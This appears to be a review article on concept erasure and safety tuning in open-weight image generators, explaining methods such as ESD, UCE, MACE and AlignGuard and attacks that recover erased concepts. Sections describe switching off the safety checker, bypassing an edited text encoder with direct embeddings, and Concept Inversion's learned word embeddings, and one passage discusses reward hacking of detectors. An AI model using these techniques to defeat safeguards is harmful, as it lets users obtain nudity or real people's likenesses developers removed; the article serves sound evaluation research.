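# Does inference-time optimization undo concept erasure and safety tuning in open-weight image generators?

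## Image generators, released weights and what erasure promises

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description. What it has learned is stored in its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. The main network of the early Stable Diffusion models has about 860 million of them. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let the public send in prompts, while others publish them. A model whose weights are published for others to download, run and alter is called an open-weight model. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion this way in August 2022, and since then anyone with a decent graphics card has been able to run it in private and modify it.

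Image generators learn from enormous collections of web images, so they learn to produce things their developers would rather they didn't, such as nudity, the style of a living painter or the face of a real person. Filtering the collection and training again takes a lot of computing. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) puts the filtered retraining behind Stable Diffusion 2.0 at 150,000 GPU-hours. So developers edit the trained weights instead. Concept erasure edits a generator so that it stops producing one chosen object, style, person or kind of content. Safety tuning trains the generator further so that it favours safe images across broad categories of harm. Both produce a new model file. The question is whether the edit holds when someone who has that file leaves the weights unchanged and searches for an input that brings the concept back.

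### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. "Latent" refers to a compressed copy of the image. An encoder network shrinks a picture to a coarse grid of numbers, and a decoder network expands such a grid into pixels. The model does its heaviest computation on the grid because most of the bits in a digital picture record detail that people don't notice.

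Training adds a random amount of noise to the grid for a real image and has a large network predict that noise from the noisy grid and the caption. The loss is the squared distance between the true noise and the prediction, ‖ε − ε(z, t, c)‖², where z is the noisy grid, t the noise level and c the caption in numerical form. Generation starts with a grid of pure random numbers, called the starting noise. In each round, the network predicts the noise in the grid, and a fixed rule called the scheduler removes some of it. After a few dozen rounds, the decoder turns the grid into a picture in a single pass. With a deterministic scheduler, the same weights, prompt and starting noise always give the same picture.

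The prompt enters through a text encoder, a separate network that turns the words into a text embedding, which is a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. Layers called cross-attention then feed the embedding into the picture. Each of them computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where Q comes from the half-cleaned grid, K and V come from the text embedding, and d is the length of the vectors. For each spot in the picture, the layer measures how well each word matches, converts the matches into shares that add up to one, and blends the words' values in those shares. The maps of these shares in *A-STAR* (2023) tie each word to a place: the map for "cat" is strongest where the cat is.

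An image generator draws a car with more than its cross-attention layers. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar car pictures and found that the cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car". The self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another, contributed car features either way. So an edit could stop the word "car" from producing a car but leave the model able to draw one. Much of the dispute about erasure concerns that possibility.

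One more ingredient, classifier-free guidance, makes pictures follow the prompt closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, dropped the description at random during training and put an empty marker in its place, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without a description. At generation time the program asks for both predictions at every step and combines them:

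guided prediction = ε(z, ∅) + α · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

Here ∅ is the embedding of the empty prompt and α is the guidance scale. (Ho and Salimans wrote the formula as (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z, ∅), which is the same with α = 1 + w.) At α = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at α = 1 the result is the plain prediction for the prompt. Above 1, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains, the process also moves away from what the network would draw with no prompt. Users normally work well above 1, which makes the images less varied. The empty prompt is a second text input, and many programs let the user replace it with a "negative prompt".

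### Searching while the weights stay fixed

Someone who uses a generator through a website controls little besides the prompt, but someone who holds the weights can intervene at four points. They can change the prompt, or skip the text encoder and supply their own text embedding, including one that no sentence would produce. They can also choose the starting noise, which the program would otherwise draw at random, and alter the half-cleaned grids or the noise predictions between steps.

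Inference-time optimization searches over any of these while the weights stay fixed. If M is the whole pipeline, u is whatever the user varies, and R is a function that scores the picture, the search looks for the u that maximizes R(M(u)). Typically the program makes a picture, scores it, uses the weights to calculate which way each number in u would have to move to raise the score, moves it a little, and repeats: u′ = u + η · ∂R/∂u, where η is the step size. To bring back an erased concept such as garbage trucks, the user would choose an R that gives higher scores to pictures resembling garbage trucks.

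Fine-tuning changes the weights, producing a new model that may respond to ordinary prompts again. Deleting a safety filter is much easier than either method. The first Stable Diffusion came with a separate checker that censored finished pictures. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered the checker and found that it targeted sexual content but not violence or gore. Users with the files didn't need to fool it, because the code was public and anyone could switch the checker off without changing the generator.

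Much of the work on inference-time optimization has nothing to do with erasure. Researchers use it to make images fit their prompts or to raise a preference score, which is a network's estimate of how much people would like an image. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sort existing methods by whether they vary the noise, the text embedding or the negative slot. Their own method directly optimizes the noise prediction at every denoising step. Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, optimize the embedding of the empty prompt. They argue that directions in an embedding space tend to be meaningful, unlike most directions in raw noise.

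These searches need far more computation than generating an ordinary picture, though not much in absolute terms. On an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, Zhang and colleagues generated an ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5 picture in 1.34 seconds. Their search over the denoising path took 16.7 seconds, a search over the text embedding took 16.6, and a search over the noise took 427. They describe the noise search as about ten times slower than their own, but by their timings it is nearer 26 times slower. Kim and colleagues used a single L40S, a cheaper card, and needed between four and a half and seventeen minutes per picture, depending on how intensively they optimized, compared with nearly twenty for noise optimization. All of these methods used between 11 and about 20 gigabytes of memory, which a high-end gaming card can supply. None of the timings is for recovering an erased concept, which could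 be easier or harder than raising a preference score, but they do give an order of magnitude of seconds to minutes on one card.

### The promise and the adversary

Gandikota and colleagues argued for erasure by contrasting it with filters. Anyone with the files can remove a filter, or a rule that steers each denoising step away from nudity, because both are code separate from the weights. An edit to the weights leaves no such code to remove. They therefore wrote in their abstract that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", and in their introduction they called the edited weights "safe to distribute". Their project page was more careful, describing the edit as "not easy to circumvent because it modifies weights", which means only that circumvention takes effort, not that no input can achieve it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image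 Diffusion Models* (2025) still described concepts erased by this method as "irrecoverable", more than a year after the first published attacks on it.

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) presents one of those attacks and defines the adversary against whom such a promise must hold. This person has the weights and all the components of the erased model, knows which erasure method the developers used, can find example images of the concept with a search engine, and has a fair amount of computing power, but cannot modify the weights. The paper rules out modifying the weights because fine-tuning on enough example images would trivially undo the erasure.

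Keeping the weights fixed is an unrealistic limit on an attacker, since anyone who has downloaded a model can change it, but it makes sense as an experimental control. If an erased concept comes back while the weights are unchanged, new training cannot have put it there.

That leaves three questions that are easy to confuse. Does the edited model still contain the concept? Can a user recover it through inference-time optimization? Is doing so easier than alternatives such as fine-tuning the model or downloading an unedited one?

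Recovering an erased concept through a search does not prove that the weights still encode it, because a search with enough freedom can produce a picture without relying on anything the model learned. The path search of Zhang and colleagues is an example. With a common kind of scheduler, the final grid is a weighted sum of the starting noise and the prediction at each step, so a search that sets those predictions freely could reach any grid, whatever the weights contain. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by pulling each prediction back toward the model's own. When they removed the pull, FID, a standard measure of distance from real photographs (lower is better), rose from 131 to 236. A short prompt allows far less freedom, so a garbage truck that returns through a prompt is much better evidence that the weights still encode garbage trucks. A failed search does not prove that the concept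 is gone, since someone may later build a better search.

The answer to the third question depends on who is asking. An attacker who only wants the pictures will use the easiest method and will not care that a slow search also works, but a developer who has announced that the concept is gone should care a lot.

### Counting a success

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a detector finds the erased concept in the output. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea as the "concept risk" of a model M. This is the expected value of φ(M(p)), where p is an input drawn from a distribution P, and φ is a detector that returns 1 if a picture shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't. This value depends on the choice of P and φ. A model can have a risk near zero on ordinary prompts and a high risk on optimized ones.

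An average failure rate also hides the effect of repeated attempts. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), after a standard erasure of nudity, the usual nudity detector (NudeNet) flagged 9 of 200 images. With twenty random starting noises for each of the 200 prompts, it flagged 212 of 4,000. The rate is about 5% in both cases, but a user who generates twenty images per prompt gets about one flagged image per prompt on average, without any optimization.

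For objects and styles, the detector is usually an image classifier. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts a church or a garbage truck as present when it is the top guess of the object classifier ResNet-50, and an artist's style as present when the artist is among a style classifier's top ten guesses. For some other objects, a vision-language model answers a yes/no question about the picture. *VisualErase* (2026) uses a stricter test for Van Gogh, reporting only the top guess, and by that standard the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeds 76% of the time. In the tests of Pham and colleagues, the classifier recognised a cassette player in only 6.4% of the unedited model's pictures. An erased model that scores 0.2% on that test has therefore lost about six percentage points, and an attack that raises the score to 6.2% has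 recovered nearly all of the unedited model's performance.

Classifiers also get worse on pictures from erased models. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for concept erasure, checked three classifiers against hand labels, and all three did well on ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures but much worse on those from erased models. Face detectors have a similar problem. In the VisualErase experiments, three attacks on a model without Taylor Swift's face produced eight pictures that the detector scored as recoveries, but *VisualErase* reports that none of them is recognisably Swift. The developers were judging their own method, but they printed all eight pictures and left the uncorrected rates in their table.

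Nudity rates are the hardest to compare, because NudeNet gives a confidence score for each body part and every group chooses its own threshold. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* sets the threshold at 0.45. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) sets it at 0.7 and counts four labels. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses 0.6, but its labels include feet, armpits and bellies, so a beach photograph could count as a failed erasure. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to offset false positives. Detectors also miss nudity. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports 68% accuracy for a nudity detector on real images, with a missed-detection rate of about 21%. Some groups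 now add a second judge. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) pairs NudeNet with a multimodal language model because of such errors.

Any of these measures becomes less trustworthy once somebody optimizes for it. CLIP similarity, for example, comes from a pair of networks that place pictures and texts in a shared space, where closer means a better match. When Zhang and colleagues made it the target of their search on Stable Diffusion 3, it rose from 29.5 to 45.6, while two preference scores stayed the same. Another measure of prompt match rose from 84 to 89, so the gain was partly real, but the CLIP figure alone is not a reliable measure of it. Researchers call the part that isn't real reward hacking. It can inflate the reported success of an attack that targets a detector and is then scored by that same detector,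 and it can do the same for a defence. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* uses NudeNet to guide some of its training, so it labels the NudeNet grades of those models a same-classifier diagnostic and relies on a different detector for its main result.

A score of zero also needs checking, because a model can reach it by losing one concept or by losing the ability to draw much of anything. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* points out that a low flag rate does not show that the scene still matches the request. In one comparison in *VisualErase*, an older erasure method called SalUn held six of seven nudity attacks to 0%, but its FID worsened from 14.0 to 31.1.

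Human raters are the obvious check on these results. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) criticises relying on detectors alone and puts the same questions about recovered images to people and to a vision-language model; both ranked the paper's own attack first. People are probably the best judges available for objects and faces, but style is harder to judge. When Gandikota and colleagues asked participants to rate how close pictures came to an artist's work, pictures by similar artists also got high ratings, and the researchers concluded that style is "highly subjective". Pham and colleagues showed their fifty raters five genuine works next to each test picture, which gave them a basis for comparison but didn't establish how close a picture had to be to count as a match.

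## How concept erasure and safety tuning change a model

To erase a concept, a developer must decide which weights to change and what the model should generate when a prompt includes that concept. Most of the standard methods date from 2023 and 2024, and researchers still compare new work against them. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), for example, includes three methods from 2023, ESD, Ablating Concepts and UCE, among its baselines.

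### Training the model away from a name

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, is the method that Gandikota and colleagues presented as safe even against people who hold the weights. It needs no images, only the concept's name. The developer makes two copies of the generator, freezes one and trains the other. At each step the copy in training partly denoises a picture for a prompt such as "garbage truck". The frozen copy predicts the noise in that half-finished picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the training program combines the two predictions into a target:

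target = ε\*(x, ∅) − η · [ε\*(x, c) − ε\*(x, ∅)]

x is the half-finished picture, c is the concept's name, ∅ is the empty prompt, ε\* is the frozen copy's prediction, and η is the strength of the erasure. Training reduces the squared distance between this target and the new copy's prediction for c.

The bracket isolates what the words "garbage truck" contribute. Ordinary guidance adds a multiple of that contribution, while ESD subtracts a multiple of it. Suppose that for one number in the grid the frozen copy predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.8 with it. The words contribute 0.6, so with η = 1 the target is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. With η = 0 the target would be 0.2, and the name would have no more effect than an empty prompt. Subtracting the contribution makes the name steer the picture away from garbage trucks. Guidance amplifies this effect when the edited model runs. At a guidance scale of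 7.5, the original model's guided prediction is 4.7 and the edited model's is −4.3, assuming the empty-prompt prediction is still 0.2.

Gandikota and colleagues derive the target from a goal for the new model, which is to draw an image x with probability proportional to P(x) / P(c|x)^η. Here P(x) is the original model's probability of drawing x, and P(c|x) is how likely x is to carry the label c. Meeting this goal would make pictures that look like garbage trucks rarer, whatever the prompt. But the loss applies the goal only to the prediction for the prompt c, "garbage truck", and has no term for other prompts that might produce one.

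Choosing which weights to train partly makes up for this. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters, and ESD-u trains the rest of the main network. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-x removed it from images whose prompts named him and left other artists' styles nearly untouched, while ESD-u also removed traces of it from images in other artists' styles. They recommend ESD-u for nudity, which can appear when the prompt doesn't mention it. On 4,703 test prompts, ESD-u cut images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134.

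Objects were harder to erase. Gandikota and colleagues made ten ESD-u models, each with one of ten object classes erased, and used a classifier to check the pictures. On average, recognition fell from 78.2% to 12.6% for the erased class and to 63.2% for the other nine. Erasing French horns reduced their recognition from 99.6% to 0.4%, but it also reduced recognition of the other classes from 75.8% to 49.4%. Recognition of churches fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, since the edit tended to remove the crosses and leave the buildings. A larger η erases more but also does more damage to other concepts. At η = 1, 3 and 10, the edit removed 83%, 88% and 92% of nudity and reduced accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%, 14% and 34%.

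Results reported for "ESD" can differ widely between papers. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested it on the same ten classes, also with a ResNet-50 classifier, and found the erased class in only 0.6% of pictures on average and in 1.4% for churches. Different variants or settings could explain the gap. *EMMA* describes ESD as an edit to the cross-attention layers, and *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes ESD-u as training all the parameters, although Gandikota and colleagues define ESD-u differently. A report that an attack defeats ESD is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which weights the edit changed.

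ESD's target has also outlived the network it was designed for. *EraseAnything++* (2026) adapts it to newer generators built on transformers.

### Putting something else in its place

ESD trains the model away from a concept without specifying what it should generate instead. In the method from *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari et al., 2023), the developer chooses a substitute, called the anchor. The anchor is usually a broader category, such as "cat" for the internet-famous Grumpy Cat or "painting" for Van Gogh.

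To erase Grumpy Cat, they had a chatbot write 200 prompts about cats and generated 1,000 pictures from them. They then put "Grumpy Cat" in place of "cat" in each prompt. During training, the program adds noise to one of the cat pictures and asks the model for two predictions, one for the original prompt and one for the altered prompt. The loss is the distance between them:

loss = ‖ε(x, "a cute little cat") − ε(x, "a cute little Grumpy Cat")‖

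Training holds the "cat" prediction fixed and changes only the "Grumpy Cat" prediction. If the model predicts 0.5 for "cat" and 0.8 for "Grumpy Cat" at some point in the grid, the target for "Grumpy Cat" at that point is 0.5. Because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", the edit could also affect ordinary cats, so an extra loss term keeps training the model on them. The procedure takes about five minutes per concept. Kumari and colleagues also tried labelling random cat pictures "Grumpy Cat" and training as usual, but this converged more slowly and did worse on related concepts.

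They compared editing three sets of weights: the concept's entry in the text encoder, the cross-attention layers and the whole main network. Changing only the text encoder's entry erased the concept when the prompt spelled its name correctly, but a small misspelling brought it back. With the cross-attention edit, the concept stayed erased despite such misspellings. The text encoder result was an early sign that an edit can pass every test on the intended phrase and fail on a similar one, even without optimization.

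Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, dispense with training. Their method, UCE, solves for the new weights directly in less than a minute. It changes two sets of matrices in the cross-attention layers, W_k and W_v, which turn a text embedding into the keys and values that the picture attends to. The developer lists the concepts to edit (E), a target output v\* for each, and the concepts to preserve (P). UCE then finds the matrix W that minimizes

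Σ over E of ‖W·c_i − v_i\*‖² + Σ over P of ‖W·c_j − W_old·c_j‖²

In the first sum, each edited concept should produce its new target. For an artist, the target is what the old matrix produced for a generic word such as "art", and for nudity it is what the old matrix produced for the empty prompt. In the second sum, each preserved concept should produce what it did before. Because every term is a squared distance and W enters linearly, the minimum has an exact formula:

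W = (Σ_E v_i\*c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ) · (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

A simple example shows the trade-off between the two sums. Suppose each embedding is a single number and W_old is 1. The concept to erase has embedding 1 and should now give 0, while a concept to preserve has embedding 2 and should still give 2. No single multiplier can do both, and the formula gives W = (0 + 4) / (1 + 4) = 0.8, so the erased concept still gives 0.8 and the preserved one drops to 1.6. The conflict shrinks when embeddings have more dimensions, and it disappears if the two embeddings are at right angles, because W can then treat each direction separately. Concepts with similar embeddings, such as two painters of the same school, are hard to separate.

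The conflict also grows with the number of edits. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased between 1 and 1,000 artists from a list of 1,000 and preserved the rest. With 100 artists erased, FID on ordinary prompts was 15.1, compared with 14.5 for the unedited model. With 500 erased, it was 72.4, and the pictures matched their prompts far less closely.

UCE changes how certain embeddings affect the picture. It leaves the rest of the generator unchanged, including the self-attention layers that, in the car example, produced car features whether or not the prompt mentioned a car. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), the same edit works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. RECE, a later variant, repeats the edit on embeddings that still produce the erased concept.

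### A hundred concepts in one model

*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) aims to erase many concepts together. It starts from a weakness in earlier methods, which is that editing the model's response to one word misses part of what the prompt conveys. A text encoder mixes information between words, so in "a photo of a puppy" the embeddings of the other words, and even of the marker that ends the prompt, also contain information about the puppy. When Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end marker, the model still drew a puppy.

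MACE handles this in three stages. The first is a least-squares edit, much like UCE's, that targets the words surrounding the concept's name. To erase airplanes, it gives the other words in an airplane prompt the keys and values they would have if "sky" replaced "airplane". This stage leaves the word "airplane" itself unchanged.

The next stage trains a small adapter, called a LoRA, for each concept. A LoRA is a change to a weight matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-4 LoRA has 8,000 numbers to train instead of a million. MACE generates eight pictures of the concept, uses an image-segmentation model to mark where the object is, adds noise, and trains the adapter to reduce attention from those regions to the concept's name. The training concentrates on the later part of denoising because, early on, a portrait of the actor Paul Walker is a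 vague outline that could become anyone, and changing the model's behaviour at that point could spoil pictures of other people named Paul.

Finally, MACE merges the adapters. Averaging them makes them interfere with one another, so Lu and colleagues solve another least-squares problem to find one matrix that gives each erased phrase the output its own adapter would give and leaves other text alone. They report that this works for up to 100 concepts. They also say that it eliminates "the information of undesirable concepts", which is more than the objective implies, since it only makes regions of the picture stop attending to particular words. The final edit, like UCE's, changes only W_k and W_v.

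### Running the training backwards

An older method, gradient ascent, reverses the original training by raising the model's error on captioned pictures of garbage trucks instead of lowering it. The error can rise without limit, and the objective doesn't specify what the model should draw instead. Kumari and colleagues tried a restrained version that capped the error and penalized large changes to the weights, but it still damaged concepts close to the erased one. Fan and colleagues found that gradient ascent on airplanes, in a small generator of ten kinds of image, also damaged the other classes.

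SalUn, the method of Fan and colleagues, limits the damage by changing only half of the weights. It calculates how strongly the error on the unwanted pictures depends on each weight and selects the more sensitive half. To erase garbage trucks, for example, it trains the model on noisy pictures of them to make more similar predictions for "garbage truck" and an unrelated label such as "golf ball", while ordinary training continues on everything else. When a randomly chosen half was changed instead, the generator sometimes produced pure noise. On average across the ten object classes, the erased object still appeared in 0.2% of SalUn's pictures, compared with 57% for Forget-Me-Not, a method that pushes attention to the concept's name toward zero.

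Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, go backwards by a different route. They first fine-tune the model to produce the concept they want to remove, and they record how far each weight moved. This list of movements is the task vector, τ = θ_tuned − θ_original. Then they return to the original model and move its weights the opposite way:

θ_erased = θ_original − α · τ

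If fine-tuning on Van Gogh raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, subtracting that change from the original weight with α = 1 gives 0.47 in the erased model. The subtraction has the advantage of not depending on any prompt, but the developer still has to decide how large α should be, and a large value harms the model generally. To choose α, Pham and colleagues search at inference time for many different word embeddings that produce the concept, as an attacker might later do, and use them as test inputs.

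### Safety tuning

A developer who wants to prevent violent or harassing images in general has no single name to erase, but can use safety tuning. It adapts a method used to train chatbots, in which people compare two answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to use such comparisons. One trains a separate reward model to score pictures, then tunes the generator to produce pictures that score well. The other, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the generator on the pairs themselves.

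*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses DPO with generated image pairs instead of human judgments. A language model writes an unsafe prompt, then rewrites it without the unsafe element, changing as little else as possible. The image generator makes an image from each prompt, and training always treats the safe image as the preferred one. The pairs cover 723 harmful concepts in seven categories.

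For each pair, the program measures how accurately the generator predicts the noise in the two pictures and compares this with a frozen copy:

loss = −log σ(−β · [(L_safe − L_safe,ref) − (L_unsafe − L_unsafe,ref)])

L is the noise-prediction error, "ref" marks the frozen copy, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the bracket. Suppose the frozen copy has an error of 0.10 on both pictures. Before training, the generator has the same errors, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If the generator's error falls to 0.08 on the safe picture and rises to 0.13 on the unsafe one, the bracket is −0.05, and with β = 20 the loss falls to 0.31. The loss falls because the generator has become better at the safe picture and worse at the unsafe one, relative to the frozen copy.

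AlignGuard applies this loss to both an unsafe prompt and a safe one. With the unsafe prompt, it trains the model to answer a request for violence with a similar peaceful scene. With the safe prompt, it trains the model to favor the same peaceful picture, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore prompts altogether. Training on all the harms together worked less well, and Liu and colleagues suspect this is because harm depends on context, since a knife is harmless in a kitchen but not in a scene of harassment. So they train one adapter per category and merge them by taking each unit from the adapter in which it most often responds most strongly to unsafe prompts. They advise developers to fold the merged adapter into the weights before release, which makes it difficult to remove, whereas an adapter in a separate file would be as easy to leave out as a filter. Folding it in helps only if the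 original weights are not already in circulation.

*SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) scores the pictures a model generates during training. It bases the reward on a direction in CLIP's shared space for pictures and text, so it needs no separately trained reward model.

*SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) retrains only the text encoder, using 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts. The loss is L_u − λ·L_e, where L_u is how far the embeddings of safe prompts have moved from their original values and L_e is the same distance for unsafe prompts. Minimizing it keeps the safe embeddings near their original values and pushes the unsafe ones away from theirs, in no particular direction. On four sets of unsafe prompts, SafeText removed at least 98.7% of the exposed body parts that the original model generated, compared with 89% to 91% for MACE and 80% to 87% for ESD. Images for safe prompts change little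 because the image network is untouched.

Editing only the text encoder works well for a model on a company's server, but users of an open-weight model can bypass the edited encoder by supplying text embeddings directly to the image network, which is unchanged. The removal rates don't measure this bypass because they come from text prompts, including some generated by three automated attacks, and every text prompt passes through the encoder. AdvUnlearn, an adversarially trained relative of ESD, has the same weakness when developers apply it to the text encoder.

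### Steering without changing the weights

Before ESD, the usual way to keep a concept out of a picture was to steer the denoising. A negative prompt does this with the guidance formula alone. The user types "Van Gogh" into the slot for the empty prompt, and the program computes

guided prediction = ε(z, "Van Gogh") + α · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, "Van Gogh")]

so that each step moves toward the requested picture and away from Van Gogh. The noisy grid here is z, and c is the user's prompt.

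Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, add a third prediction. Besides the prompt and the empty prompt, the program asks the network what it would predict for a written list of harmful things, S, and subtracts a correction:

guided prediction = ε(z, ∅) + α · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅) − γ], with γ = μ · [ε(z, S) − ε(z, ∅)]

The factor μ is zero wherever the prompt is not moving the picture toward anything on the harmful list, so a harmless picture should stay nearly the same. The program can also skip the correction during the first steps, when the overall layout takes shape. The method needs no training, and users can change the list by typing.

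This is close to the arithmetic in ESD's target. Gandikota and colleagues used the idea of subtracting a concept during generation to produce training targets, which built the subtraction into the weights. Their version also worked better on ordinary prompts. On a scale from 1 to 5, their style ratings averaged 3.21 for pictures from the unedited model, 2.22 with a negative prompt, 2.00 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 1.12 with ESD-x.

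Someone with the model files can switch off negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion as easily as the safety checker. ESD, UCE, MACE and AlignGuard can't be switched off this way because they edit the model's weights, but this doesn't show how the edited weights respond to unusual inputs.

### What the training text leaves out

*SELECT* (2025) writes the common core of many erasure methods as one objective. The developer looks for the change to the weights that minimizes

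D(new(c), old(a)) + λ · D(new(R), old(R))

where c is the concept to erase, a the anchor, R the other concepts, and D a measure of how differently the new and old models behave. Ablating Concepts and UCE fit this directly. ESD fits it loosely, with a calculated target in place of the anchor. In each case, c enters as text. The objective fixes what the model should do when it receives a description of the concept and what it should do with a sample of unrelated descriptions. For all other inputs, the result depends on how the change happens to generalize.

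ESD-u trains the layers that don't read text, which may spread the effect more widely, but its training signal still comes from the concept's name. SalUn and AlignGuard train on images, but they still depend on text because they train the model's response to those images under particular prompts.

The gap appears with everyday words. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) erased concepts such as "cat" and then prompted for the concept itself, for synonyms such as "kitten" or "tabby", and for lookalikes such as "tiger". The table gives the percentage of pictures in which CLIP recognised the requested item, averaged over ten concepts. Receler is another adversarially trained method.

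| Method | Erased concept (lower is better) | Synonyms (lower is better) | Lookalikes (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 |

Every method suppresses synonyms less well than the erased concept itself. UCE preserves lookalikes such as tigers almost perfectly but still draws a recognisable kitten or tabby about two-thirds of the time. The methods that suppress synonyms better also lose more of the lookalikes. Amara and colleagues used the empty prompt as the anchor for every method that needs one, so a better-chosen anchor might improve UCE's results.

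An obvious fix is to train on more text. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) replaces the single keyword with a varied set of prompts that reliably produce the concept, and reports better erasure, less collateral damage and more resistance to recovery attacks. But the set is still finite, so this training can provide only what Pham and colleagues call conditional safety, which limits how often the concept appears for the worst prompt in a known set but guarantees nothing outside it. *VisualErase* changes the training target by pairing each picture with a matching one without the concept. It trains the model to move from the first picture to the second, both with the text and with the empty prompt.

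Pham and colleagues propose a stricter standard called unconditional safety, based on how complex an input must be before some input of that complexity brings the concept back with more than a chosen probability. They could measure this only on a toy generator of handwritten digits that took eight numbers as its prompt. After erasing the digit 0, they tried every prompt on a grid. When they had fine-tuned the model to answer a request for 0 with other digits, some other prompt still produced zeros with high probability. The task-vector edit lowered that probability at every grid resolution. With five values for each number, the grid has 390,625 points. A prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.4 becomes 59,136 numbers, which makes an exhaustive grid search infeasible.

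## Experiments that search for prompts and word embeddings

Most erasure methods train a model on a concept's name and a sample of other text, so the first attacks searched for input that the training did not cover. Some attacks learn a list of numbers that replaces a word. Others search for strings of real words that anyone could type.

### Learning a new word

Concept Inversion, the attack that Pham and colleagues published in 2023, adapts textual inversion, a technique for teaching a generator about something new, such as a particular person's dog, without retraining it. Stable Diffusion's text encoder starts by looking up each word in a table, where every entry is a list of 768 numbers called a word embedding. The attacker adds an entry for a made-up word and adjusts its numbers while everything else stays frozen. To recover garbage trucks, the program takes photographs of them, adds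 noise, and asks the erased model to predict that noise with the made-up word in the caption. It then changes the word's embedding v to reduce

loss(v) = ‖ε − ε(z, t, v)‖²

This is the same loss used to train Stable Diffusion, but it is used here to adjust only the 768 numbers in a word embedding instead of the model's 860 million weights. As described earlier, the attacker has the erased model's weights and some example pictures, and doesn't need the original model.

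Pham and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object. For each combination, they generated pictures using the object's name, then using the learned word in its place. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which a classifier's top prediction was the erased object, averaged over the ten kinds. Selective Amnesia trains the model to generate substitute pictures when given the name, while penalizing changes to weights that matter for other concepts.

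| Method | Object's name | Learned word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | 77.9 | – |
| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 59.4 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04 | 45.5 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 |
| Negative prompt | 28.6 | 76.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 23.0 | 79.5 |

Plain textual inversion failed against the last two methods because they subtract the concept at every step. Pham and colleagues overcame this by changing the loss so that the learned word also cancels the subtraction. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion was the hardest to beat, though it can also change a picture into something unrelated to the prompt.

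Learned words also recovered erased styles and faces. Human raters scored how well images matched an artist's style at 1.31 out of 5 for the erased models and 3.7 with the learned word. For two film actors, a face detector's recognition rate rose from 8% to 67%, compared with 91% for the unedited model.

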